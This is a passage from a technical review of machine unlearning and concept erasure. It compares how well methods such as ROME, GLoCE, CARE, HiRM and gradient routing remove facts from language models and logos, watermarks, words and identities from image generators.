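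Starting probability could also explain the difference. In the calculation above, one step of gradient ascent raises the loss in proportion to $(1-p)^2$. If the model gave common nouns a probability of 60 percent and proper nouns 40 percent, the loss would rise 2.25 times as fast for proper nouns, which is close to the measured ratio of 2.3. Proper nouns are usually harder to predict, so a gap of this size in starting probability is plausible. Comparing words with equal starting probabilities would distinguish the two explanations.

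The image results are mixed on whether concepts with narrower meanings are easier to remove. A golf ball was easier to remove than a cat, but removing the French horn, an equally narrow concept, did the most damage to other classes.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to predict how hard a piece of text is to unlearn. They made small random changes to the model's weights and measured the relative change in the text's log-probability. They expected text with a smaller change to be harder to unlearn. For ten samples from each of two benchmarks, this score matched the number of updates that unlearning needed. Frequent and highly probable sentences scored as hard to unlearn, while complex sentences and those with several rare words scored as easy to unlearn.

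The finding on rare words is weaker than the finding on frequency. Feng and colleagues showed only that rare-word sentences have a different score, not that they were removed from the model sooner. The printed formula also sums the changes over all words without dividing by sentence length, so a long sentence tends to score as easy whatever words it contains. Their example of a rare-word sentence, about a "sesquipedalian lecturer", uses unusual words that a model has still learned well.

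None of this covers tokens that hardly occur in the training data, such as a username that has its own entry in the vocabulary. A model would have learned little about such a token, so there should be little to remove. The model might also behave erratically when the token appears in a prompt, and unlearning methods aren't designed to fix that.

Length seems to matter less than the kind of answer. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) removed single attributes of people's profiles from models that handle both text and images. Afterwards, the models could still fill in 0.33 percent of the numbers, 15 percent of the short texts and 20 percent of the long ones, averaged over four methods and three models. They may fail more often on numbers because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, while they can often guess a city or a profession.

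Verbatim memorisation is a separate obstacle. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier work on image models and the language model GPT-Neo, which found that examples a model had memorised exactly were harder to unlearn. They wanted to know whether this is also true of text that is frequent but not memorised. Their biographies don't cleanly separate frequency from memorisation, because after 100 passes the models could complete nearly all of them. The facts in OLMo-7B are a better test because the same fact appears in many different sentences in the training data.

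Whether isolated examples are harder to remove than typical ones depends on the definition of removal. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) describes theoretical work in which removal succeeds if the edited model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the example. By that standard, examples unlike the rest of the data can be harder to remove, sometimes harder than retraining. A typical example is easy to remove because the model learns nearly the same thing from the remaining data, so retraining without it would change little. However, the model then keeps producing the same kind of content. Deleting one photograph of a MacBook from a training set of millions would count as easy, but the model would still generate the Apple logo.

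Some evidence also suggests that models process easy and hard examples differently. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) traced which internal connections each example relies on, and found that easy examples mainly used connections in earlier layers, while hard ones used deeper layers. The paper grouped examples by difficulty, so it doesn't establish that rare or narrow ones rely on earlier layers.

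### Rare facts are harder to write in

Studies of editing seem to contradict the fourth view. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took about 100,000 medical facts and counted how many papers in the PubMed database mention both the subject and the object of each fact. They then used several editing methods to write the facts into language models. In the table, a rare fact has fewer than 10 such papers and a popular one has at least 1,000.

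| Method | Facts | Edit succeeds | Also succeeds when reworded | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | rare | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| ROME | popular | 98.7% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| MEMIT | rare | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEMIT | popular | 89.9% | 50.0% | 97.4% |

ROME edits succeeded equally often for rare and popular facts, but the edits to rare facts carried over less well to other wordings. In a separate test on the medical model BioMedLM, accuracy after ROME edits was 16 percent lower, in relative terms, for rare facts than for popular ones.

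Much of this gap comes from the type of fact. About 90 percent of the rare facts were one-to-many, meaning one question has several correct answers, as when a disease has several complications. A model can then give a true answer that doesn't match the test's answer. Before editing, accuracy on facts with a single answer hardly depended on frequency.

These results are also compatible with easy removal, because Yi and colleagues were adding knowledge that the models mostly lacked. If a model knows almost nothing about a rare disease, it has few related facts that a new fact could connect to or that would make an old one hard to remove. The last column gives more direct evidence about collateral damage. Editing rare facts changed other facts about as often as editing popular ones did, which shows no sign of extra damage. According to the calculation with rare keys, however, the damage would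 fall on other rare facts, and these averages don't show those separately.

When a model has already learned a fact, rarity makes that fact easier to override. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things each training step mentioned. They then gave the largest model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had it complete the same sentence. The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in ten training steps or fewer, and less likely when they had appeared together in at least 100. The test changed no weights, so a removal method can't explain the difference. It must come from how firmly the model had learned the fact, or from something else that distinguishes well-known facts.

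Frequency does not fully protect a fact, though. During training, the model also lost some facts it had previously answered correctly, and it lost a larger share of the frequent ones. This may be largely because it had learned more of them and so had more to lose.

### Large logos and famous logos

LU-500 contains the only direct evidence on how a logo's area relates to its removal. Li and colleagues measured the area, position and visual complexity of each logo and correlated them with the results of the guidance method SEGA. Most correlations were weak, especially with the CLIP scores. The clearest pattern was in SSIM, where larger logos kept more of their pixel structure and visually complex ones lost more of it.

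At face value, then, small logos are easier to change, which fits the fourth view. But the way SEGA works could produce the same pattern. At each step, its three settings adjust only about 1, 5 and 10 percent of the elements in the noise prediction. At the weakest setting, most of a logo that covers 3 percent of the picture would go untouched at any one step, even if every adjustment fell on it. SSIM could explain the result for complex logos, because shifting fine lines by a pixel or two lowers the score a great deal, while shifting a plain shape hardly changes it. A lower SSIM also doesn't mean the logo is gone, as the redrawn logos under strong guidance showed.

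Li and colleagues ranked logos by resistance to removal. Hyundai Motor is at the top with a similarity score of 0.834, followed by China Aerospace Science & Industry (0.830). At the bottom are Orange (0.091), Wells Fargo (0.184), Amazon (0.212), Target (0.216) and the fuel company World Kinect (0.221). If frequency in the training data determined the ranking, Amazon and Target should be near the top and China Aerospace near the bottom.

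But the ranking is a poor test of the frequency effect because it comes from rewriting prompts, not from changing weights. A car prompt that omits the word "Hyundai" still produces a car with a badge on the front. Each company also has only about ten implicit prompts, and pictures with no detected logo score zero, so Orange's average of 0.091 could come from a single picture whose logo region barely changed.

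The frequency results from language models suggest that the Apple logo, which is small but common, should be much harder to remove than the logo of a small local firm. On this view, the logos that companies most want to remove are hard to remove, and their small size helps little.

*Obliviate* removed the Coca-Cola logo almost completely. This is the best result on a famous logo, and it goes against the prediction. Appearing often in the training data may strengthen the model's memory of a logo, but it may also strengthen the logo's link to the company's name, which the method relies on. Coca-Cola was the only brand in that test, so there is no rarer logo to compare it with. Running the same method on logos of similar size but with very different numbers of training pictures would show which effect is stronger.

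## Whether a small feature can be separated inside the model

*Obliviate* removed the Coca-Cola logo, but in its sample pictures the can also lost its red and white design. Retraining can't show whether the model stored the two together or the method removed both although they were stored separately, but a much narrower edit can. If changing one direction in one layer removes a mark and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, the mark was separable, and the damage from other methods was caused by the methods themselves. A failed edit is weaker evidence, because a better edit may exist.

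### A watermark in a church generator

The cleanest removal of a small mark was in an older kind of image generator. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. This kind of network turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass, and is trained against a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The model they edited had been trained on 126,000 photographs of churches and took no prompt. Some of its pictures had text resembling a stock-photo watermark across the middle or along the bottom.

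The researchers first tried switching off units, which are channels of a layer, each with one number for each position in the picture. They marked the text by hand in ten generated pictures, found the 60 units that responded to it most strongly, and set either the top 30 or all 60 to zero. They then tried a rank-one edit, the kind of weight change that ROME later used to edit facts. The table shows how many watermarks remained in 1,000 pictures.

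| Edit | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the unit count removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit removed all the watermarks and changed little else that the researchers could see.

To find the edit, they collected the layer's input vectors at the marked positions in the ten pictures. They rescaled these vectors so that directions common in ordinary pictures counted for less, and took the direction $d$ that best captured the marked text. As the target output, they used one picture in which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark cleanly. They trained the weights to reproduce that output, but allowed only a rank-one change that depended on the input's component along $d$. The layer's output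 stayed the same wherever that component was zero.

The edit was learned from a picture made by zeroing units, yet it worked better than zeroing units. A likely reason is that the watermark's direction ran across many units, each of which also helped to draw churches. Suppose a layer has 512 units and the watermark's direction is spread evenly over 60 of them. Zeroing 30 of those removes half of the watermark's squared length and, on average, 5.9 percent of an unrelated feature's. Zeroing all 60 removes the whole watermark and, on average, 11.7 percent of an unrelated feature's squared length. Deleting only the watermark's direction also removes the whole watermark, but the average loss to an unrelated feature is only 0.2 percent. The real direction was probably spread over more than 60 units, since four watermarks remained after 60 units were zeroed.

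The watermark's small area did not hinder the edit. In the layers that suit this kind of edit, the vector at one position largely determines what appears there. Bau and colleagues checked this by generating small patches separately from the rest of the picture, and the patches usually looked the same as they did in the full picture. When an edit is triggered by the content at a position, the background can't outweigh a small feature as it can in a loss summed over the whole picture.

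Bau and colleagues gave no score for damage to the churches in the watermark test, but they did for other edits. In one, they replaced domes with spires and measured how much the rest of the picture changed, using LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look to people. The rest of the picture changed less when the edit had less freedom. The score was 0.36 when they fine-tuned all the weights, 0.29 when they fine-tuned one layer, and 0.02 when they restricted changes in that layer to a few directions. The restricted edit also changed the most dome pixels successfully, 92 percent compared with 41 percent for full fine-tuning.

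Edits to a face generator also removed other small objects. A rank-one edit based on one pair of earrings removed many other kinds of earrings. Removing glasses took three directions and left traces. Some faces kept the side arms, and the skin behind the missing lenses still looked refracted. The model evidently generated this distortion separately from the frame.

The church watermark may have been an unusually easy case. It can appear on any church, so it wasn't linked to a particular building in the way a logo is linked to a product. The generator also produced only one kind of scene, so far fewer concepts could overlap with the watermark than in a general-purpose image model.

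### The layers that spell out words

Large text-to-image models have at least one narrow channel of this kind, for lettering. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues tested for it in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025), using two prompts for a sign, each with a different word. They generated an image from the first prompt but replaced the text keys and values in a single attention layer with those from the second. If the second word appeared on the sign, that layer controlled the wording.

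In Stable Diffusion 3, one layer of 24 controlled the words written in the picture. In DeepFloyd IF it was one of 22, and in SDXL it was three of 70. These layers contain between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of each model's parameters. When a different prompt was inserted at these layers, the written words changed, but most of the rest of the prompt had no effect. If it described a book cover instead of a sign, the picture still showed a sign.

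The researchers used this to keep offensive words out of pictures. For each of 400 prompts that asked for such a word, they inserted a harmless substitute only in the relevant layers. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3. The first score measures how many characters the text in the picture shares with the offensive word.

| Method | Match with the offensive word | Toxicity of the text | Whole image, SSIM |
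|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute word in one layer | 0.32 | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| Substitute word in the whole model | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| Negative prompt | 0.77 | 0.407 | 0.53 |
| SLD, adapted to text | 0.73 | 0.568 | 0.87 |

Unrelated words share some letters, so a score of about 0.30 probably means the offensive word is gone. Changing one layer worked almost as well as changing the prompt everywhere, and it preserved much more of the picture. The negative prompt changed the picture about as much as a full rewrite but left most of the word. LU-500 found the same weakness on the same family of models, so the way the model stores small marks can't fully explain the poor results there.

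The substitution works only if someone spots the word in the prompt and supplies another, though. A prompt for a MacBook doesn't mention the Apple logo, so there is no word to replace, and the logo itself has no letters. A written logo such as Coca-Cola's may pass through the same layer, which would be easy to test. The method also removes nothing from the model, which can still write the offensive word as soon as the substitution stops.

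### Switching off dictionary entries at each position

Sparse autoencoders can find a concept without relying on a single word. *SAeUron* applies one separately at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. In a 512-pixel picture, each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 96-pixel logo would cover about nine positions. The method gives the autoencoder's dictionary entries for the target concept a negative value, but only where they are more active than average. In the sample pictures, the entries for "butterfly" were active only on the butterfly, whatever the background.

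The tests used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 objects with 50 painting styles. The method removed a target style from 97 percent of the pictures, and a classifier still recognised 99 percent of the other styles and 98 percent of the objects. It removed a target object from 84 percent of the pictures, and the classifier still recognised 90 percent of the other objects but only 77 percent of the styles. Confining the edit to some positions evidently didn't prevent damage to style, which is a property of the whole picture.

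That loss depended on the removal method. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights that matter most to the target, removed 87 percent of the target objects and kept 96 percent of the other objects and almost all of the styles. ESD removed 92 percent but kept only 56 percent of the other objects and 44 percent of the styles.

Part of the problem may be the dictionary. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder trained without labels can spread one concept over several entries. Conversely, *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), on video generators, notes that entries active for a target often support other content too. It therefore compares prompts that contain the target with related prompts that don't, and favours the entries that differ. *SharedSAE* (2026) derives the effect of its own edits, but adds that the directions it selects need not include all of the concept's directions.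 If a trace of a logo survived such an edit, the model might still represent the logo separately from other content, in directions the dictionary missed.

To separate concepts more cleanly, *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that gives different concepts different patterns of active dictionary entries. This changes how the dictionary represents the concepts, but not how the underlying image model stores them.

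Another response is to use the dictionary only to produce training targets. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) calculate what one block of the network would output if the target's entries were weaker, then fine-tune that block to produce this output without the dictionary. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, the average rate of successful removal across four concepts was 36 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method. The method also avoids changing activations during sampling, a step that Cassano and colleagues found often leaves visible artifacts.

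Removing a concept by editing one part of a model doesn't show that the model stores the concept only there. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists methods that locate concepts in single feed-forward weights, in neurons of the cross-attention layers, in parts of the text encoder and in whole transformer blocks. These findings are compatible because the layers run one after another. A concept may have to pass through several of them, and blocking it at any one can keep it out of the image.

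### Gates that open only for the target

GLoCE, which Lee, Lim and Chun (2025) introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leaves most positions alone by design. After a layer has produced the vector $x$ for a position, GLoCE replaces it with

$$f(x) = (1-s)\,x + s\,(Px+b), \qquad s = \sigma\big(\alpha(\lVert V^T(x-\beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma)\big)$$

In GLoCE, the matrix $P$ removes the target's main directions and maps the remainder onto the main directions of a stand-in concept. The gate $s$ is close to 0 or 1 at most positions. To set the gate, GLoCE generates a few pictures of the target and subtracts the average vector $\beta$ of a broader concept, such as "a celebrity". The columns of $V$ are the main directions of what remains. The threshold $\gamma$ is set using similar people, since the gate should stay closed for their faces. In sample pictures of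 two celebrities side by side, GLoCE replaced one face and preserved the other.

It did much worse on flowers and dogs. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased two flower species and two dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4. These targets are narrow in meaning but fill much of the picture. The table shows the results for one flower and one dog using NLCE, the paper's proposed method.

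| Method | Camellia still present | Other flowers kept | Chesapeake Bay retriever still present | Other breeds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 8% | 63% | 32% | 42% |
| RECE | 0% | 70% | 0% | 61% |
| GLoCE | 92% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| NLCE | 12% | 84% | 16% | 79% |

In the paper's figures for these two targets, GLoCE harmed the neighbours less than most methods did but rarely removed the target, although the paper describes it as removing the target and harming the neighbours. The gate probably stayed closed, because one breed differs too little from the others to pass the threshold. GLoCE was better at removing the other two targets, leaving 32 percent of the alpine sea holly and 28 percent of the bluetick hounds. All the figures for surviving targets are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 pictures per target, so small differences mean little.

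NLCE first weakens the target's directions in the cross-attention layers and restores some of what neighbouring concepts need. It then finds words in the prompt that still carry the target and sets the features to zero at the positions that attend to those words. NLCE had the best balance of any method in the test, but it still lost between 16 and 24 percent of the other flowers and breeds.

NLCE's gate starts from words, so if a prompt mentions a "MacBook" but not its logo, the attention from "MacBook" would presumably cover the whole laptop. GLoCE's gate responds to the image features at each position, so in principle it could open on the lid without any word for the logo. The papers also tested celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles, but not logos.

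### An edit before the picture starts

An edit can also act on the text encoder, which runs before the image network. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) built on earlier evidence that the first block of the CLIP encoder strongly affects visual attributes. They first pushed that block's activations for nudity towards random directions. On a set of risky prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 25 percent to under 1 percent. But on ordinary prompts, the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture also fell sharply, from 0.31 to 0.19.

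The HiRM paper attributes the damage to the information in the early blocks, which represents basic parts that many concepts share. Later blocks combine these parts into specific meanings. HiRM therefore still changes only the first block, but bases the changes on the last block's output. Training adjusts the first block until the encoder's final output for the target concept matches either random vectors or the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" in place of "Van Gogh".

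When trained with the broader concept as its goal, HiRM removed 96 percent of the target objects on UnlearnCanvas and kept 98 percent of the others. When the target was nudity, CLIP similarity on ordinary prompts fell only slightly, from 0.315 in the original model to 0.306. Both versions intervene in the same early block, so the large difference in damage comes mostly from their different training goals.

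HiRM also shows that a concept can reach the picture by more than one route. Flux uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5. Replacing only the CLIP encoder with an edited one reduced the rate at which a set of adversarial prompts produced nudity from 88 percent to 38 percent. With ESD, which edits the image network, the rate was 41 percent, and with both methods together it was 13 percent.

Like closed-form editing, editing the text encoder seems poorly suited to removing marks that the prompt doesn't name. It could help only if part of the encoder's vector for "MacBook" controlled the logo and not the laptop, and no one has tested whether it does. If a watermark appears regardless of the prompt, there is nothing in the encoder to edit.

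### Protecting what the target shares

One person's face has most of its structure in common with other faces, so erasing an identity tests whether a method can tell the shared part from the distinctive part. AdaVD, an earlier method, subtracts the target's direction $t$ from the value vectors in cross-attention. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, replace $t$ with

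$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

where the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep. The inverse shrinks any part of $t$ that lies in directions those concepts use heavily, much as the rescaling did in the watermark edit. Their method is called CARE. A large $\gamma$ turns $d$ back into $t$, and a small one protects the kept concepts more.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the target's squared length lies along the direction of a concept to keep. Subtracting $t$ removes the target completely, but it also removes a share $q$ of the other concept. Fully protecting the other concept leaves a share $q$ of the target. The unwanted effect of either choice is small if $q$ is 0.1 and large if $q$ is 0.9. However, what remains of the target need not look like it; removing a particular actor, for example, may leave an ordinary face.

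The researchers call Bruce Lee separable and Melania Trump entangled with other faces. For Bruce Lee, CARE lowered the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture from 0.308 to 0.184, compared with 0.207 for AdaVD. It also did less damage to pictures of Tom Cruise, with an FID of 5.9 compared with AdaVD's 13.1. For Melania Trump, CARE lowered similarity only from 0.298 to 0.219 and did slightly more damage than AdaVD to pictures of Anne Hathaway, with an FID of 6.9 compared with 6.5.

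A smaller experiment varied $\gamma$. At 0.05 and 0.1, the method protected the other faces so strongly that both targets remained almost unchanged. At 0.2, similarity was 0.172 for Bruce Lee and 0.216 for Melania Trump. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 lowered Trump's figure only to 0.210. More of the entangled identity remained, but removing it did not do more damage. At a $\gamma$ of 0.2, Anne Hathaway's FID was 5.1, better than Tom Cruise's 6.5. Two targets, each with a different comparison face, are too few to establish a pattern.

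The choice of concepts to protect also matters. When the protected concepts were close to Bruce Lee, his similarity score stayed at 0.229, compared with 0.172 when they were chosen not to overlap with him. This fits the calculation, since protecting concepts close to the target also protects much of the target.

The paper's results for cartoon characters show how much the damage can vary between methods for the same pair of concepts. Erasing Snoopy with MACE, which fine-tunes the model, gave a similarity of 0.208 and an FID of 118 on pictures of Mickey Mouse. CARE gave 0.194 and an FID of 4.4. But CARE's edit is strong only where the prompt's vectors resemble the target's, so a prompt for Mickey may hardly trigger it. The comparison shows that a method can distinguish the two names, which is easier than removing Snoopy from a picture that contains both. A prompt for a laptop might likewise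 fail to trigger the removal of its logo.

### Building the separation in

All of these edits depend on a separation that training happened to produce. A developer who knows in advance what may need to be removed can try to create one. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let each training example update only a chosen part of the network. In a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits, this put the digits 0 to 4 in one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 in the other. In language models, they directed the updates from text on a chosen topic to an extra set of units, then deleted those units after training.

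Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Examples from the unwanted domain update only the parameters reserved for it, which the developers later set to zero. They used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it balanced removing that knowledge and preserving the rest better than data filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as after RMU, a method that works on a finished model.

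Single passages are a much smaller target than biology. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that when a language model memorises repeated passages of natural text, the memory becomes mixed with its general language ability and is hard to remove later. They gave each passage its own set of neurons, which were active whenever that passage came up in training. Switching these neurons off afterwards removed much of the memorised text and preserved general ability, including in models with about a billion parameters. The mixing therefore resulted from ordinary training and isn't necessary for memorising a passage.

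These experiments used language models and small image networks. Applying the method to a logo would require labels marking where the logo appears in each training picture, because the model also learns about laptops from the same picture. Geom-Erasing already collects such labels, though it puts them in the captions.

### Why training tends towards the broader change

Ordinary fine-tuning may not find a narrow solution even when one exists. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) studied language models that behaved badly on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalize changes in its behavior on other subjects. The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and random changes to the weights affected it less.

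A single linear layer shows how this can happen. Let a neighbour's input be $c$ and the target's input be $k = c + s$, where $s$ is the part specific to the target. Suppose $c$ and $s$ are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 0.9 and 0.1. Gradient descent on the target alone changes the weights along $k$, which moves the neighbour's output 90 percent as far as the target's. An update along $s$ doesn't change the neighbour's output, but the weights must change 3.2 times as much to have the same effect on the target. Without a penalty for damage to the neighbour, nothing in training favours this larger change.

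This suggests why removal spreads when the training examples show only what should disappear. If the examples all show MacBooks, the model may be able to remove the logo more easily by changing how it draws laptops than by changing only the lid. The study added a behaviour to language models, so its result applies to removal from image models only by analogy. But the church experiments fit it, since fine-tuning all the weights changed the surroundings of the domes far more than the restricted edit did. Similarly, when Staniszewski and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL to write better text, training small add-on matrices in all the attention layers made the pictures much less varied, while training only the three layers for lettering had little effect on the rest.

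### What the precise edits rule out

The church watermark example rules out the strongest version of the superposition argument, that shared directions make it impossible to remove a feature without visible damage. The removal may still have faintly damaged many rare features, because the researchers counted watermarks and looked at the pictures but didn't search for that kind of damage.

Methods that erase Snoopy about equally well do different amounts of damage to Mickey Mouse, so the overlap between the two concepts doesn't alone determine the damage. But in the test on flowers and dogs, no method kept more than 84 percent of the other classes. There may be a limit to how well any method can separate very similar concepts, or nobody may have found the right edit yet.

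This result most supports the view that removal methods miss their target, because ten hand-marked pictures were enough to find a watermark that had no name. But when the researchers zeroed the units they had chosen using those pictures, some text remained and the churches were distorted.

None of these image experiments varied how often the target appeared in training, so they barely test the claim that rare features are easier to remove. The church generator put a watermark in up to 9 percent of its pictures, so a mark can be common in a model's output and still be removed cleanly.

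The church experiment would be worth repeating on a logo. Someone could mark the Apple logo by hand in ten generated pictures of laptops, look for a direction that separates the logo from the bare lid, and edit one layer of a text-to-image model along that direction. If the logo disappeared and the laptops stayed the same, the poor results in LU-500 would be due to the methods.
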